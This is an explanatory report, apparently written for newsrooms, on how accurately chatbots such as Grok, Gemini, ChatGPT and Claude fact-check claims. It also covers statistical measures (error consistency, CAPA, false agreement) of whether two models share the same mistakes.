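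Grok's 57.9% agreement with the fact-checkers doesn't mean that it was wrong about the other 42.1%. The fact-checkers often disagreed with one another, so even a perfect checker would have scored well below 100%. Suppose that each of the three fact-checkers rated every post, that all three agreed on 39% of them, and that two of the three agreed on the other 61%. On average, two fact-checkers then agree on 39% plus a third of 61%, which gives the 59.3% in the study. A model scores highest if it sides with all three on the first group and with the majority on the second. It then agrees with the average fact-checker on 39% plus two thirds of 61%, or about 80%. The maximum is lower if all three sometimes gave different ratings.

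Grok's score should be judged against a maximum of about 80% and a typical professional fact-checker's score of 59%. By that standard, Grok did about as well as another fact-checker would. But a simple agreement rate counts a disagreement between "false" and "partly false" the same as one between "false" and "true". Professionals may mostly disagree in the first way and a model more often in the second, yet their scores could still match. Using the score to measure accuracy also assumes that fact-checkers are right when they agree.

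Some of the disagreement arises before anyone judges the post, because someone has to turn the chatbot's written reply into a verdict. For Wack and Warren's study, two people independently sorted 100 of Grok's replies into true, false, mixed and declined. They agreed on 84%. When both saw a clear true or false, they agreed 99% of the time, so nearly all the disagreements involved "mixed". Claude, which sorted the replies for the full study, chose "mixed" more often than either person. In the full study, Grok's verdict was mixed on 20.0% of 24,439 posts, and Grok declined to judge 2.1%. A test that excludes the mixed and declined replies scores Grok on only 78% of the posts, probably the easier ones.

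### News from the same day

Suzgun and colleagues tested models on recent events with new questions every day. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected stories from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash turned each day's stories into 150 multiple-choice questions with five options each, for a total of 2,100. Six models with web search answered the questions, typically within 24 hours of the stories' publication. One question was which city had hosted the second round of US-brokered peace talks between Ukraine and Russia.

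Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, followed by Grok 4 (95.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7%), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4%), GPT-5 (85.0%) and GPT-4o mini (69.0%). Gemini 3 Flash had also generated the questions, so its 0.6-point lead over Grok 4 means little. The researchers wanted to test the systems the public uses, but they sent their questions through APIs from servers in the United States.

The models were much more accurate when they were given answer options. On 6 April the researchers asked the same questions with and without options, and had three LLMs mark the free answers. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on the marker. It fell by 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4 and 22 for GPT-4o mini. Readers who ask a chatbot about the news don't supply five possible answers, so the lower scores are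 closer to the accuracy they get.

Having answer options to choose from also partly explains why the models still got 51% to 61% of the US and Canadian questions right when the researchers turned off web search, compared with 89% to 97% with search. Guessing alone would give 20%, and a model that knows the background can often rule out some of the options.

Every model did worst in Hindi, where accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi but often relied on English pages about the same topic. For example, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the models answered with the 10% to 12% given in English sources. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Part of the gap arises because BBC Hindi runs more local stories, which models find harder in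 any language. Searches from American servers may also favour English pages.

The answer key also had faults. Suzgun and colleagues corrected four defective answers but left some debatable ones. One question asked for the length of the border between India and Bangladesh, and the key used the BBC article's figure of 2,500 miles. The usual figure, 4,096 km, matched a different option, so a model that chose it lost the point. Of the 1,497 errors the researchers classified, 137 were badly formatted answers in which the model had found the right information. These problems make the models look slightly worse than they were. The team had no time to give people the same questions, so there is no human score for comparison.

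The most worrying result for fact-checking came from questions that contained a mistake. Over four days the researchers altered one detail in each of 100 US and Canadian questions. One altered question credited a 53% figure to the Heritage Foundation, though the article had credited it to the Center for Progressive Reform. The safe response was a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", rather than the tempting 53%.

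| Model (February 2026) | Ordinary questions | Questions with a false premise | Pointed out the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | About 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |

The first column covers all six services over two weeks. On the four days of the experiment, these models scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions in English, so the drops in accuracy are real. GPT-5 did little better than guessing, which would score 17%. Claude noticed most of the mistakes but often chose a wrong option anyway. That is less dangerous for a reader than it looks in the middle column, because pointing out the mistake at least gives a warning.

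Suzgun and colleagues call this experiment suggestive because it is small, covers one language, and uses mistakes they designed. Still, people who check a rumour usually put the rumour into the question. For example, they might ask "Why did the mayor resign?", which assumes that the mayor resigned, instead of "Has the mayor resigned?"

These questions also differ from a fact-check in that a trusted outlet had already published the answer to nearly every one, and the models had to find it. Someone checking a picture that appeared an hour ago may be asking about something no trusted outlet has covered yet.

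### Before and after a fact-check appears

From February 2026, Full Fact tested chatbots on claims its reporters were checking. The reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim and put it to the chatbots just before their own article came out, then again after publication. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, all through APIs.

In the first five months Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, counting each claim once even if several models got it wrong. At least one model got 33 of these claims wrong before publication, and Full Fact found errors on the other six afterwards. Counting each model separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication: 23 from Grok, 11 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine from ChatGPT and seven from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the Gemini models. These counts can't be turned into accuracy rates, because Full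 Fact doesn't give the total number of claims it tested and its list leaves out every claim that all the models got right.

The list is more useful as a guide to the kind of claim that causes trouble. Of the 33 claims, 27 were about a picture or a video. Models took AI-generated scenes for real ones and placed real footage in the wrong country or year. (OpenAI's complaint that the questions linked to posts instead of including the files matters here, since a model that couldn't open the image was judging it from the surrounding text. But many readers share links in the same way.)

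Full Fact's list of errors after publication covers only six of the 33 claims. On five of them, at least one model repeated an old error. Grok, for example, still described a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. On the sixth, Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then made a new error by stating that Mamdani was not the mayor.

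Google said that Gemini "consistently debunked" the same claims when it tested them on the Gemini website. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the charity's articles were already online, so the results can't show what the website would have answered on the day the claims were spreading. OpenAI's and Google's objections are fair reasons not to treat the trial as a measure of their public products. A fair test of those products would have to use the apps and take place before any fact-check appeared.

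Similar evidence comes from the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) tracked how often Grok's replies on X mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service that ASL19 runs. The number rose from three on 27 February to 147 the next day, and reached 560, in 17 languages, by the ceasefire on 8 April. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations in that time. When posts claimed that footage of a bombed girls' school in the city of Minab came from Afghanistan or Pakistan, Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings.

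ASL19's figures show that Grok used professional fact-checks within hours during a war, but they don't measure its accuracy. The analysis covers only replies that mention Factnameh, so it leaves out those in which Grok used a worse source or none. The total is also small compared with the number of checks users probably requested. They would have made roughly 320,000 requests in those 40 days if they had continued at the rate Wack and Warren estimated for January and February, about 8,000 a day, though most were probably about other subjects. ASL19 also says that Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated material. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) had reported the same weakness in an analysis of about 130,000 posts from the June 2025 conflict.

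A fact-check can help a chatbot only if the chatbot can access it. Some fact-checking organisations block AI companies' crawlers, and in a survey that ASL19 cites, 22.6% of respondents didn't know whether they did.

On settled questions the picture is calmer. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a benchmark that the charity launched in 2026, describes ten weeks in which staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day and marked the answers by hand. The subjects included voter ID and support for asylum seekers. No chatbot repeated the central falsehood on any of the more sensitive questions. Their usual mistakes were to present an old figure or policy as current, or to describe a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. (NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) also found that chatbots did better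 than expected, on 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia.)

The benchmark's title points to a weakness of tests that ask each question once. A chatbot can answer the same question wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday, so a single round of questions measures only one day's answers. A reporter who asks once could get either answer.

### Which verdicts to rely on

A chatbot's verdict is most dependable when a person has already checked the claim and the chatbot has found the result. Users can confirm this by opening the link and checking that the article covers the same claim, not just the same subject. They can't do this when an answer has no link, and most of Grok's replies on X cite no source.

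Plain facts from established news reports come next, if the question is neutral and the user reads the source. Users can reasonably ask a chatbot with web search for a date or the location of a meeting. They should be more careful with local stories and with languages in which the model may turn to English pages. They should also leave the rumour's details out of the question.

No one should publish or dismiss a new picture or video based only on a chatbot's answer, especially during a war or in the first hours of a story, when there may be no reliable information for the chatbot to find. Indicator's *who gets grokked the most* also advises against relying on a single Grok check for fast-moving news, though it allows that Grok may be "more right than wrong at scale". A checker that is right about most posts can still be wrong about most of the difficult ones. If the model declines to give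 a verdict on such a claim, the user should treat the claim as unresolved.

Professional fact-checkers often disagree about ratings of degree, such as "half true" or "mostly false", so these ratings deserve less weight than a plain "true" or "false", whether they come from a person or a model. Asking the model which part of the claim is wrong and then checking that part is more useful.

Published scores also come out months after the models they describe. By the time Full Fact reported its trial in August 2026, Google was already calling the Gemini models in it out of date. An editor who wants to know how accurate the model staff use now is will probably have to test it in-house. A hundred recent claims from the newsroom's own work are enough for a first estimate, if staff check them with the product they normally use before any fact-check of those claims has appeared. A score of 80% on 100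 claims has a margin of error of about eight points either way, which is precise enough to identify a bad checker but not to rank two good ones.

The record of a model's fact-checks should list the claim, date, model and verdict for every question, including abstentions. Totals are not enough to compare two models later, because two models that each score 80% on the same 100 claims may have missed the same 20 or have no errors in common.

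## Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

Two models that each score 80% on the same 100 true-or-false claims agree on only 60 of them if they never miss the same one, and checking with the second model then exposes every mistake the first one makes. If they miss the same 20, they agree on all 100 and the second check exposes none of the mistakes. More agreement means more shared mistakes when the scores are the same, as here, but agreement can be badly misleading when the scores differ from one pair of models to the next.

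### Why agreement rates mislead

Two accurate models agree on most claims because both are usually right. If each is right about 90% of true-or-false claims and they err independently, both are right about 81% of the claims and both are wrong about 1%, so they agree on 82% without sharing any weakness. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same example to explain why agreement has to be judged against accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 70% of the time would agree on only 58% of claims. If such a pair agrees on 82%, they are wrong on the same claims more often than independent models would be.

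| | Accurate pair, independent errors | Weaker pair, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 90% | 70% |
| Both right | 81% | 61% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 21% |
| Agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Agreement expected from independent errors | 82% | 58% |

An agreement rate of 82% alone doesn't show which column describes two models. In the accurate pair, checking with the second model catches nine in ten of the first model's mistakes, compared with three in ten in the weaker pair.

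### The same wrong answer

One way around the problem is to look only at questions that both models got wrong and count how often they chose the same wrong option. Kim and colleagues did this for 71 models and found that pairs matched 60% of the time, against a third by chance. They also compared 349 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 12,032 harder questions that mostly offered ten options. Those models matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. That is more than three times the chance rate, compared with slightly less than twice in the smaller set. Every pair in the larger set and 97.5% of pairs in the smaller one matched more often than chance.

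Kim and colleagues estimated how much each feature of a pair of models added to its match rate, with the other features held fixed, and found that more accurate models overlapped more. By their estimates, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average match about 13 points more often in the 71-model set and about five points more often in the larger one. This makes it harder to choose a second checker, because the most accurate models are also the ones most likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

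The chance figure of one third assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer picks evenly among the wrong options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) points out that models don't always do this, because they favour answers in certain positions on the list. Suppose two unrelated models, when wrong, both choose the first wrong option 50% of the time, the second 30% and the third 20%. They will match on 25% + 9% + 4%, or 38%, of their joint errors without sharing any belief about the subject. The paper therefore compares models with a baseline that keeps each one's preferences. On 46 difficult science questions, it still found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models partly shared their confident errors, and all four models it tested got the same six questions wrong. That is too few questions to measure the overlap precisely.

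The match rate also leaves out how often both models are wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites Kim and colleagues' finding that pairs gave the same wrong answer on 9.2% of all questions in the 71-model set and 17.7% in the larger one. The larger set had a lower match rate but almost twice the rate of shared errors, because its questions were harder and both models were wrong more often.

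The match rate is useless for true-or-false verdicts because each claim has only one possible wrong verdict, so two models that are both wrong always match.

### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Error consistency, a measure that researchers first used to compare image-recognition programs with people, keeps all the questions and subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. It takes the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, subtracts the share expected from independent errors, and divides by the largest excess possible:

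error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The accurate pair in the table scores (0.82 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, which is 0. The weaker pair scores (0.82 − 0.58) ÷ 0.42, or 0.57. A score of 1 would mean the two models are right and wrong on exactly the same claims. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses error consistency for the same reason to compare fact-checking systems.

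Goel and colleagues found two faults in error consistency. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so it would have scored Grok's and Gemini's conflicting mistakes about the Armenian traffic jam as alike, even though a reader who saw both replies would know something was wrong. It also ignores how sure each model was. If one model gives a claim a 51% chance of being true and another gives it 49%, they reach opposite verdicts although their estimates hardly differ.

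Their replacement, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement or CAPA, keeps the formula and changes what goes into it. Observed agreement becomes the probability that the two models give the same answer. Expected agreement becomes the probability that independent models would both be right, plus the probability that both would be wrong and land on the same wrong answer. Take two models that each choose correctly among four verdicts 80% of the time. Independent models would both be right on 64% of claims and both wrong on 4%, and a third of that 4% would match by luck, so expected agreement is 65.3%. If the two actually give the same verdict on 79% of claims, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.39. (Chatbots don't normally show their probabilities. In that case the measure treats each answer as 100% certain.)

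Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other companies in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues reached the same result by a different method, though the two teams drew partly on the same leaderboard.

Models also grade answers from similar models more generously. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the same questions and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges favored models more similar to themselves after the researchers controlled for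 accuracy. The closest case in the inventory is X's Community Writer, although its Grok filter predicts how raters will vote and doesn't judge whether a note is true.

### False claims that pass both models

Unlike these scores, false agreement lets an editor see how many false claims will get through two checks, because it is the share of false claims that both models accept. Gorbett and colleagues show that three numbers determine it: the share of false claims that the first model accepts (p1), the share that the second accepts (p2), and the error correlation between them (r).

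false agreement = p1 × p2 + r × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

The first part, p1 × p2, is the false agreement that independent errors would produce, and the second part is the extra overlap. Both parts can be derived by scoring each model 1 on a false claim it accepts and 0 on one it rejects. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so the average product is false agreement. That average equals the product of the two models' average scores, p1 × p2, plus the covariance, which measures how far the scores rise and fall together. The covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

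Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. Then p1 × p2 is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09, so a correlation of 0.3 gives 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7%. For 1,000 false claims:

| Error correlation | Both accept the claim | Only one accepts it | Neither accepts it | Share of the first model's mistakes that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 180 | 810 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 37 | 126 | 837 | 63% |
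| 0.68 | 71 | 58 | 871 | 29% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0% |

The third row uses the average correlation between copies of one model in the forecasting study. Even a correlation of 0.3 nearly quadruples the number of false claims that pass both models.

The second check can be worthless even when the correlation is low. In the earlier example, a newsroom model accepts 5% of false claims and a reader's chatbot accepts 30%. If the chatbot repeats all of the newsroom model's mistakes, it catches none of the false claims that the newsroom model accepted. Yet the correlation is then only 0.35, the highest possible with these error rates, because the chatbot also makes many mistakes of its own. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report the correlation as a fraction of its maximum possible value. In this example, that fraction would be 1.

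Choosing a second model only because it differs from the first can let more false claims through. By the same formula, if two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will accept 55 of every 1,000 false claims. If the second model is replaced with one that accepts 20% but has a correlation of 0.3 with the first, both will accept 56.

When two chatbots both rate a claim as true, the chance that it is false depends on how many of the claims readers ask about are true. Suppose half are, each model rates 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones as true, and the correlation between the models' errors is the same for both kinds of claim. After one model rates a claim as true, the chance that it is false is 10%. After both do, the chance is 1.2% if the models err independently, 4.2% if the correlation is 0.3, and still 10% if the second model always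 repeats the first.

The same formula works for true claims that both models reject, with p1 and p2 as each model's rate of rejecting true claims. Two models can share many errors of one kind and few of the other, so each kind needs a separate count.

### What 15 models showed

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement among 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models came from five families and had between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters, the internal numbers set during training. The researchers compared the models in pairs on five sets of claims and measured each model's verdict in two ways. One was the probability that the model would answer "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The other was a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true.

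Judged by their unadjusted written answers, the models accepted the same false claim 30.2% of the time. Much of that came from a tendency to answer yes. When the researchers raised the threshold for a yes so that the models answered yes only as often as one type of probe did, false agreement fell to 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes. If the errors had been independent, the rates would have been 9.3% for the written answers and 5.4% for the probes. The probes shared fewer errors because they were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers.

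Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but changed the rate of false agreement by less than one percentage point. With that type of probe, the average error correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 and false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. One reason is that two of the five families had only one model each, so these models, both weaker than average, appeared only in mixed pairs. Without them, mixed pairs still did no better than same-family pairs on the second type of probe, and the one-point gain on the first type disappeared when the researchers compared only models of similar size. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

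The formula explains most of this. The models' probes accepted roughly 21% of false claims. At that rate, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would lower false agreement from 10.4% to 8.7%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower it to 4.5%.

The correlation explains a larger share of false agreement when models are more accurate. With a correlation of 0.36, independent errors account for more than 40% of false agreement at an error rate of 21%, but only about an eighth at 5%. At the lower error rate, the cut from 0.36 to 0.26 would remove about a quarter of the false claims that pass both models, though there would be fewer to remove. Current chatbots with web search are far more accurate on many claims than the models in this experiment, which could neither search nor reason before answering.

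The family comparison also used probes, which readers never see, and the claims included film reviews and short reading-comprehension questions. It is therefore weak evidence about how much switching brands would help a news desk, though it is good evidence that a different brand name doesn't guarantee independent errors.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without that knowledge. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask each model about both. For example, they would pair "The mayor resigned on Monday" with "The mayor did not resign on Monday". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If both models accept both statements, they have accepted the same false claim, and researchers can count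 this shared error without knowing whether the mayor resigned.

Counting contradictions gives only a minimum number of shared errors. If two models both reject the true statement and accept the false one, their answers are as consistent as a correct verdict. In one of the paper's examples, two models accept the same false statement in 10 of 100 pairs of statements and also accept the true one in six of those, so contradictions reveal six of the 10 shared errors. In the actual results, after removing the effect of the models' tendency to say yes, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, depending on which of three sets of claims they were judging. Contradictions alone could prove errors in only 2% to 11% of what they jointly accepted.

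Gorbett and colleagues also prove that without labels there is no useful upper limit on how many errors two models share, because however consistently the models answer, everything they agree on could in principle be wrong. An editor can use opposite claims to reject a pair of models that contradict themselves together, but a pair that passes may still share many errors. The method also needs real opposites. "The bridge is in Kent" and "The bridge is in Essex" would distort the count because both can be false.

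A second approach is to check more closely the agreed claims that the models were least sure about. The researchers used the probes' certainty to pick the most doubtful 10% of agreed claims, and 23% of these were false agreements, compared with 10% in a random selection. This requires access to a model's internal workings, which users of ChatGPT or Gemini don't have.

### How much agreement is too much

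A correlation or a CAPA score compares two models with a hypothetical pair whose errors are independent, and researchers disagree about what that pair should look like. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that the choice of pair can decide the result. The criticism comes partly from inside the field, since Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' study and Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper that applied the farming comparison to algorithms.

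Their main objection is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose 800 of 1,000 false claims are so crude that neither model ever accepts them. The other 200 are so well made that each model accepts half of them at random, independently of the other. Each model then accepts about 100 claims, or 10%. If all the claims were equally difficult and the models erred independently, they would accept about 10 of the same claims. Instead, they both accept about 50, a quarter of the 200 well-made claims, and the formula gives an error correlation of 0.44. Yet within each group of claims, one model's verdict doesn't help predict the other's.

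Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to separate overlap caused by question difficulty from other kinds of overlap. The method estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the right and wrong answers, then predicts how likely each test-taker is to get each question right. Any overlap beyond that prediction counts as excess. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that many models choose counts as hard to reject. When they reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

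Goel and colleagues also looked at difficulty, and found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. They were testing whether difficulty explained why models become more similar as they improve, while Jo and colleagues were testing whether it explained the overlap as a whole, so both results can be correct.

Jo and colleagues point out a limitation of the new result. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is, so the method infers it from the models' answers. If every model has absorbed the same false belief and gets a question wrong, the method treats the question as hard and finds no shared error. The researchers tested this by first analyzing only OpenAI's models, which probably share a good deal of training, and found almost no excess correlation. As they added models from other companies, some of which correctly answered questions that OpenAI's models got wrong,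 a correlation among OpenAI's models appeared.

They repeated the test with programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, controlling how every program was built. Forty of the programs were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests looked unrelated when compared only with one another, and their overlap showed only when the comparison included other kinds of programs. In the paper's words, "measuring monoculture is hard precisely when monoculture exists".

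Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of shared answers, so making the baseline more detailed doesn't settle the matter. For the 71-model leaderboard, which had 72 models in their version, they conclude that the data can't show whether the models err independently or are all too alike to tell. On the more varied Hugging Face leaderboard, the models fell into two groups by who made them, not by which subjects they were good at. They take this as evidence of some real monoculture. They recommend including varied models and questions, deciding beforehand which causes of agreement to treat as normal, and reporting the results under several baselines.

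At first, the cause does not matter to someone who needs the second check to catch what the first one missed. In the example, 50 false claims pass both models whether the analyst attributes this to correlation or difficulty. False agreement is a count of claims, so it needs no baseline.

The right fix depends on the cause. If the 200 claims are hard for every model, switching to a rival model will change little, and better evidence or a human check will help more. If two models have learned the same falsehood and others haven't, a different model may catch it.

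An error correlation measured on last year's archive can't predict how many false claims will pass two models this week, even if neither model has changed, because the mix of claims may be different. Suppose a busy news week raises the share of well-made claims from 20% to 60%. Each model now accepts 300 of 1,000 false claims, and both accept 150 of the same claims, up from 50. The error correlation meanwhile falls from 0.44 to 0.29.

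### Models that often disagree

Several studies have found that chatbots often disagree about real claims. An early version of *@Grok Is This True?* compared the replies of the Grok and Perplexity bots to the same posts on X in 2025. The bots agreed on 52.6% of posts and gave opposite verdicts, one true and one false, on 13.6%. On the remaining third, at least one bot gave a less definite answer.

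Wack and Warren seem to have found much more agreement between models from the same two companies. They took 600 requests that X users sent to Grok in early 2026, 200 each from those Grok judged true, false and mixed. A Perplexity model with web search then judged each post's central claim without seeing Grok's answer.

| Grok's verdict | Perplexity: accurate | Perplexity: inaccurate | Perplexity: mixed or unresolved |
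|---|---|---|---|
| True (200) | 149 | 28 | 23 |
| False (200) | 36 | 142 | 22 |
| Mixed (200) | 100 | 67 | 33 |

When Perplexity could settle a post, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, compared with roughly half in the earlier study. Most of the gap comes from the counting. Wack and Warren's percentages exclude the unsettled posts, and also Grok's mixed verdicts, which Perplexity almost never matched. Including both, and weighting Grok's true, false and mixed verdicts by how often it gave each, brings agreement down to about 58% and opposite verdicts to about 13%. The two studies cover different periods and used Perplexity in different ways, but the relationship between the models is nearly the same in both.

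Wack and Warren warn that their check would miss errors the two models made in the same direction. It can show, as intended, that Grok doesn't simply say yes or no to everything, but not that Grok's answers were right.

The highest disagreement figures come from Lenz, a company that runs a fact-checking platform. Lenz has a business interest in this research, since a dedicated fact-checking service looks more useful if chatbots contradict one another. The first version of *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), published in May, reported that five AI systems disagreed on 672 of 1,000 claims submitted by the platform's users. In August, Lenz's chief executive and two co-authors repeated the test with newer models, new claims and a five-point scale from "True" to "False" (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, *Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's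 Sonar Deep Research, all with web search, disagreed on 632 of 997 claims, or 63%.

This test counts a claim as a split even if four of the five systems choose "True" and the other chooses "Mostly True". In 400 of the 632 splits, the two most distant verdicts were one step apart. In the other 232, they were at least two steps apart, including 34 claims, about 3% of all those tested, where one system chose "True" and another "False". Some of the systems also used the scale differently. Gemini chose "True" or "False" for 83% of claims and Sonar for 43%, and these two gave the same verdict least often, on 49% of claims. They may often have assessed the facts the same way but chosen different labels. The prompt also didn't let systems abstain, so a system with no good evidence still had to pick a verdict.

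Jordanov and colleagues also asked each system to rate its confidence, and the systems gave 76% of their answers a 9 or 10 out of 10. The five systems agreed more often when all were highly confident, but high confidence from one system is only weak evidence that another would agree.

*Beyond Benchmarks* can't measure shared error because nobody established the right answers for the claims. The five systems were unanimous on 365 of them, but we can't tell from the study how many of those verdicts were wrong.

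### How disagreement and shared error fit together

Two models can disagree often and still share many errors, because the disagreements and shared errors occur on different claims. In the table for 1,000 false claims, two models with an error correlation of 0.3 contradict each other on 126 claims and both accept 37, almost four times as many as two independent models would both accept.

For true-or-false verdicts there is an exact link between the two. Adding the two models' error rates counts each shared mistake twice and each mistake that only one model makes once. The mistakes that only one model makes are exactly the disagreements. So:

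share both get wrong = (first error rate + second error rate − disagreement rate) ÷ 2

Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of claims. Suppose two models disagree at that rate and always choose true or false. If each is wrong about 7% of claims, both are wrong about the same 0.2%. If each is wrong about 20%, both are wrong about the same 13.2%. Without the error rates, the disagreement rate is therefore almost useless for estimating how many mistakes the models share.

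Whether a comparison reveals an error can depend on which models are compared. During the June 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran, posts falsely claimed that data from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 showed China sending military cargo planes to Iran. According to NewsGuard, six of 11 leading chatbots repeated the claim as fact and the other five did not, so a comparison of all 11 would have shown disagreement. But the Grok and Perplexity accounts on X both confirmed the claim, so a user who checked one against the other would have seen no sign that it was false.

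*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern on a larger scale, in a test of 15 models. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Disagreements are also less dangerous, because a reader who gets a yes from one chatbot and a no from another knows to look further.

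### Counting shared errors in a newsroom

A newsroom that has recorded every verdict claim by claim can measure false agreement directly. Staff run both checkers on the claims that turned out to be false and count the ones that both accepted. An abstention doesn't count as acceptance.

Measuring shared errors takes more false claims than measuring accuracy, because shared errors are rarer. Suppose each checker accepts about 10% of false claims, and both accept the same four in a sample of 100. The true rate of shared errors could then be anywhere from about 1%, which would mean the errors are independent, to about 10%, which would mean they overlap completely. With 37 shared errors in 1,000 false claims, the margin of error is a little over one percentage point either way. Few newsrooms have 1,000 recent false claims, so most will have to pool records with others or accept a rough estimate.

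Running one of the checkers twice on the same claims takes little effort and gives a baseline. If products from two different companies are wrong on the same claims about as often as two runs of one product are, adding the second product gives about as much protection as running the first one again.

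## Where the shared mistakes come from

Two models can get the same claim wrong for several reasons, and a list of their shared errors doesn't show which one applies. Both may have learned the same falsehood in training, or both may have read the same faulty page, which someone may have written for chatbots to find. Or the company that runs a chatbot may have changed something that affects every user. An editor can often tell these causes apart by changing one thing, asking again and checking whether the same wrong answer comes back.

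### Beliefs learned in training

Companies usually train an LLM in two stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. The company then trains it further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies. Either stage can leave two models with the same error. If a myth appears on thousands of pages and its correction on a handful, a model trained on those pages will probably repeat the myth, whichever company built it. Facts that changed after both models were trained, such as who runs PayPal, also cause shared errors.

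The second stage affects how a model answers more than the information it contains. If raters at two rival companies both prefer replies that sound confident and accept the question's premise, both models may learn to accept a rumour built into a question, even one absent from both models' training data.

There is evidence that separate models drift in the same direction. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) asked five models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2, to review 742 books, then compared the results with readers' reviews on Goodreads. On a positivity scale from 0 to 1, one Llama model's average was above 0.85 for most of the books, while the readers' averages were spread across the whole scale. Other models narrowed the range of opinion to a similar extent and in a similar direction. Making the answers more random or asking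 the model to write as a particular person didn't fix this, and the researchers suspect that the second stage of training is the cause.

The experiment is about opinions and uses models that are long out of date, so it doesn't show that current chatbots share false beliefs. Narrowing isn't always bad. When the models wrote code, they used fewer methods than human programmers, but their programs were more often correct and efficient.

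Newer evidence about facts is less direct. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same maker share more wrong answers, which fits this explanation, but such models have more in common than their training text. NPR describes a recent study in Nature in which researchers asked models about China's government and leaders in Chinese and in English. The answers in Chinese were more positive, and the pattern held for other countries with little media freedom. A government that controls most of what appears in a language may therefore influence every model that learns from text in that language. Shared text can also spread correct answers. Wack and other researchers found that models may do much better on false stories once fact-checking articles about those stories enter the training data.

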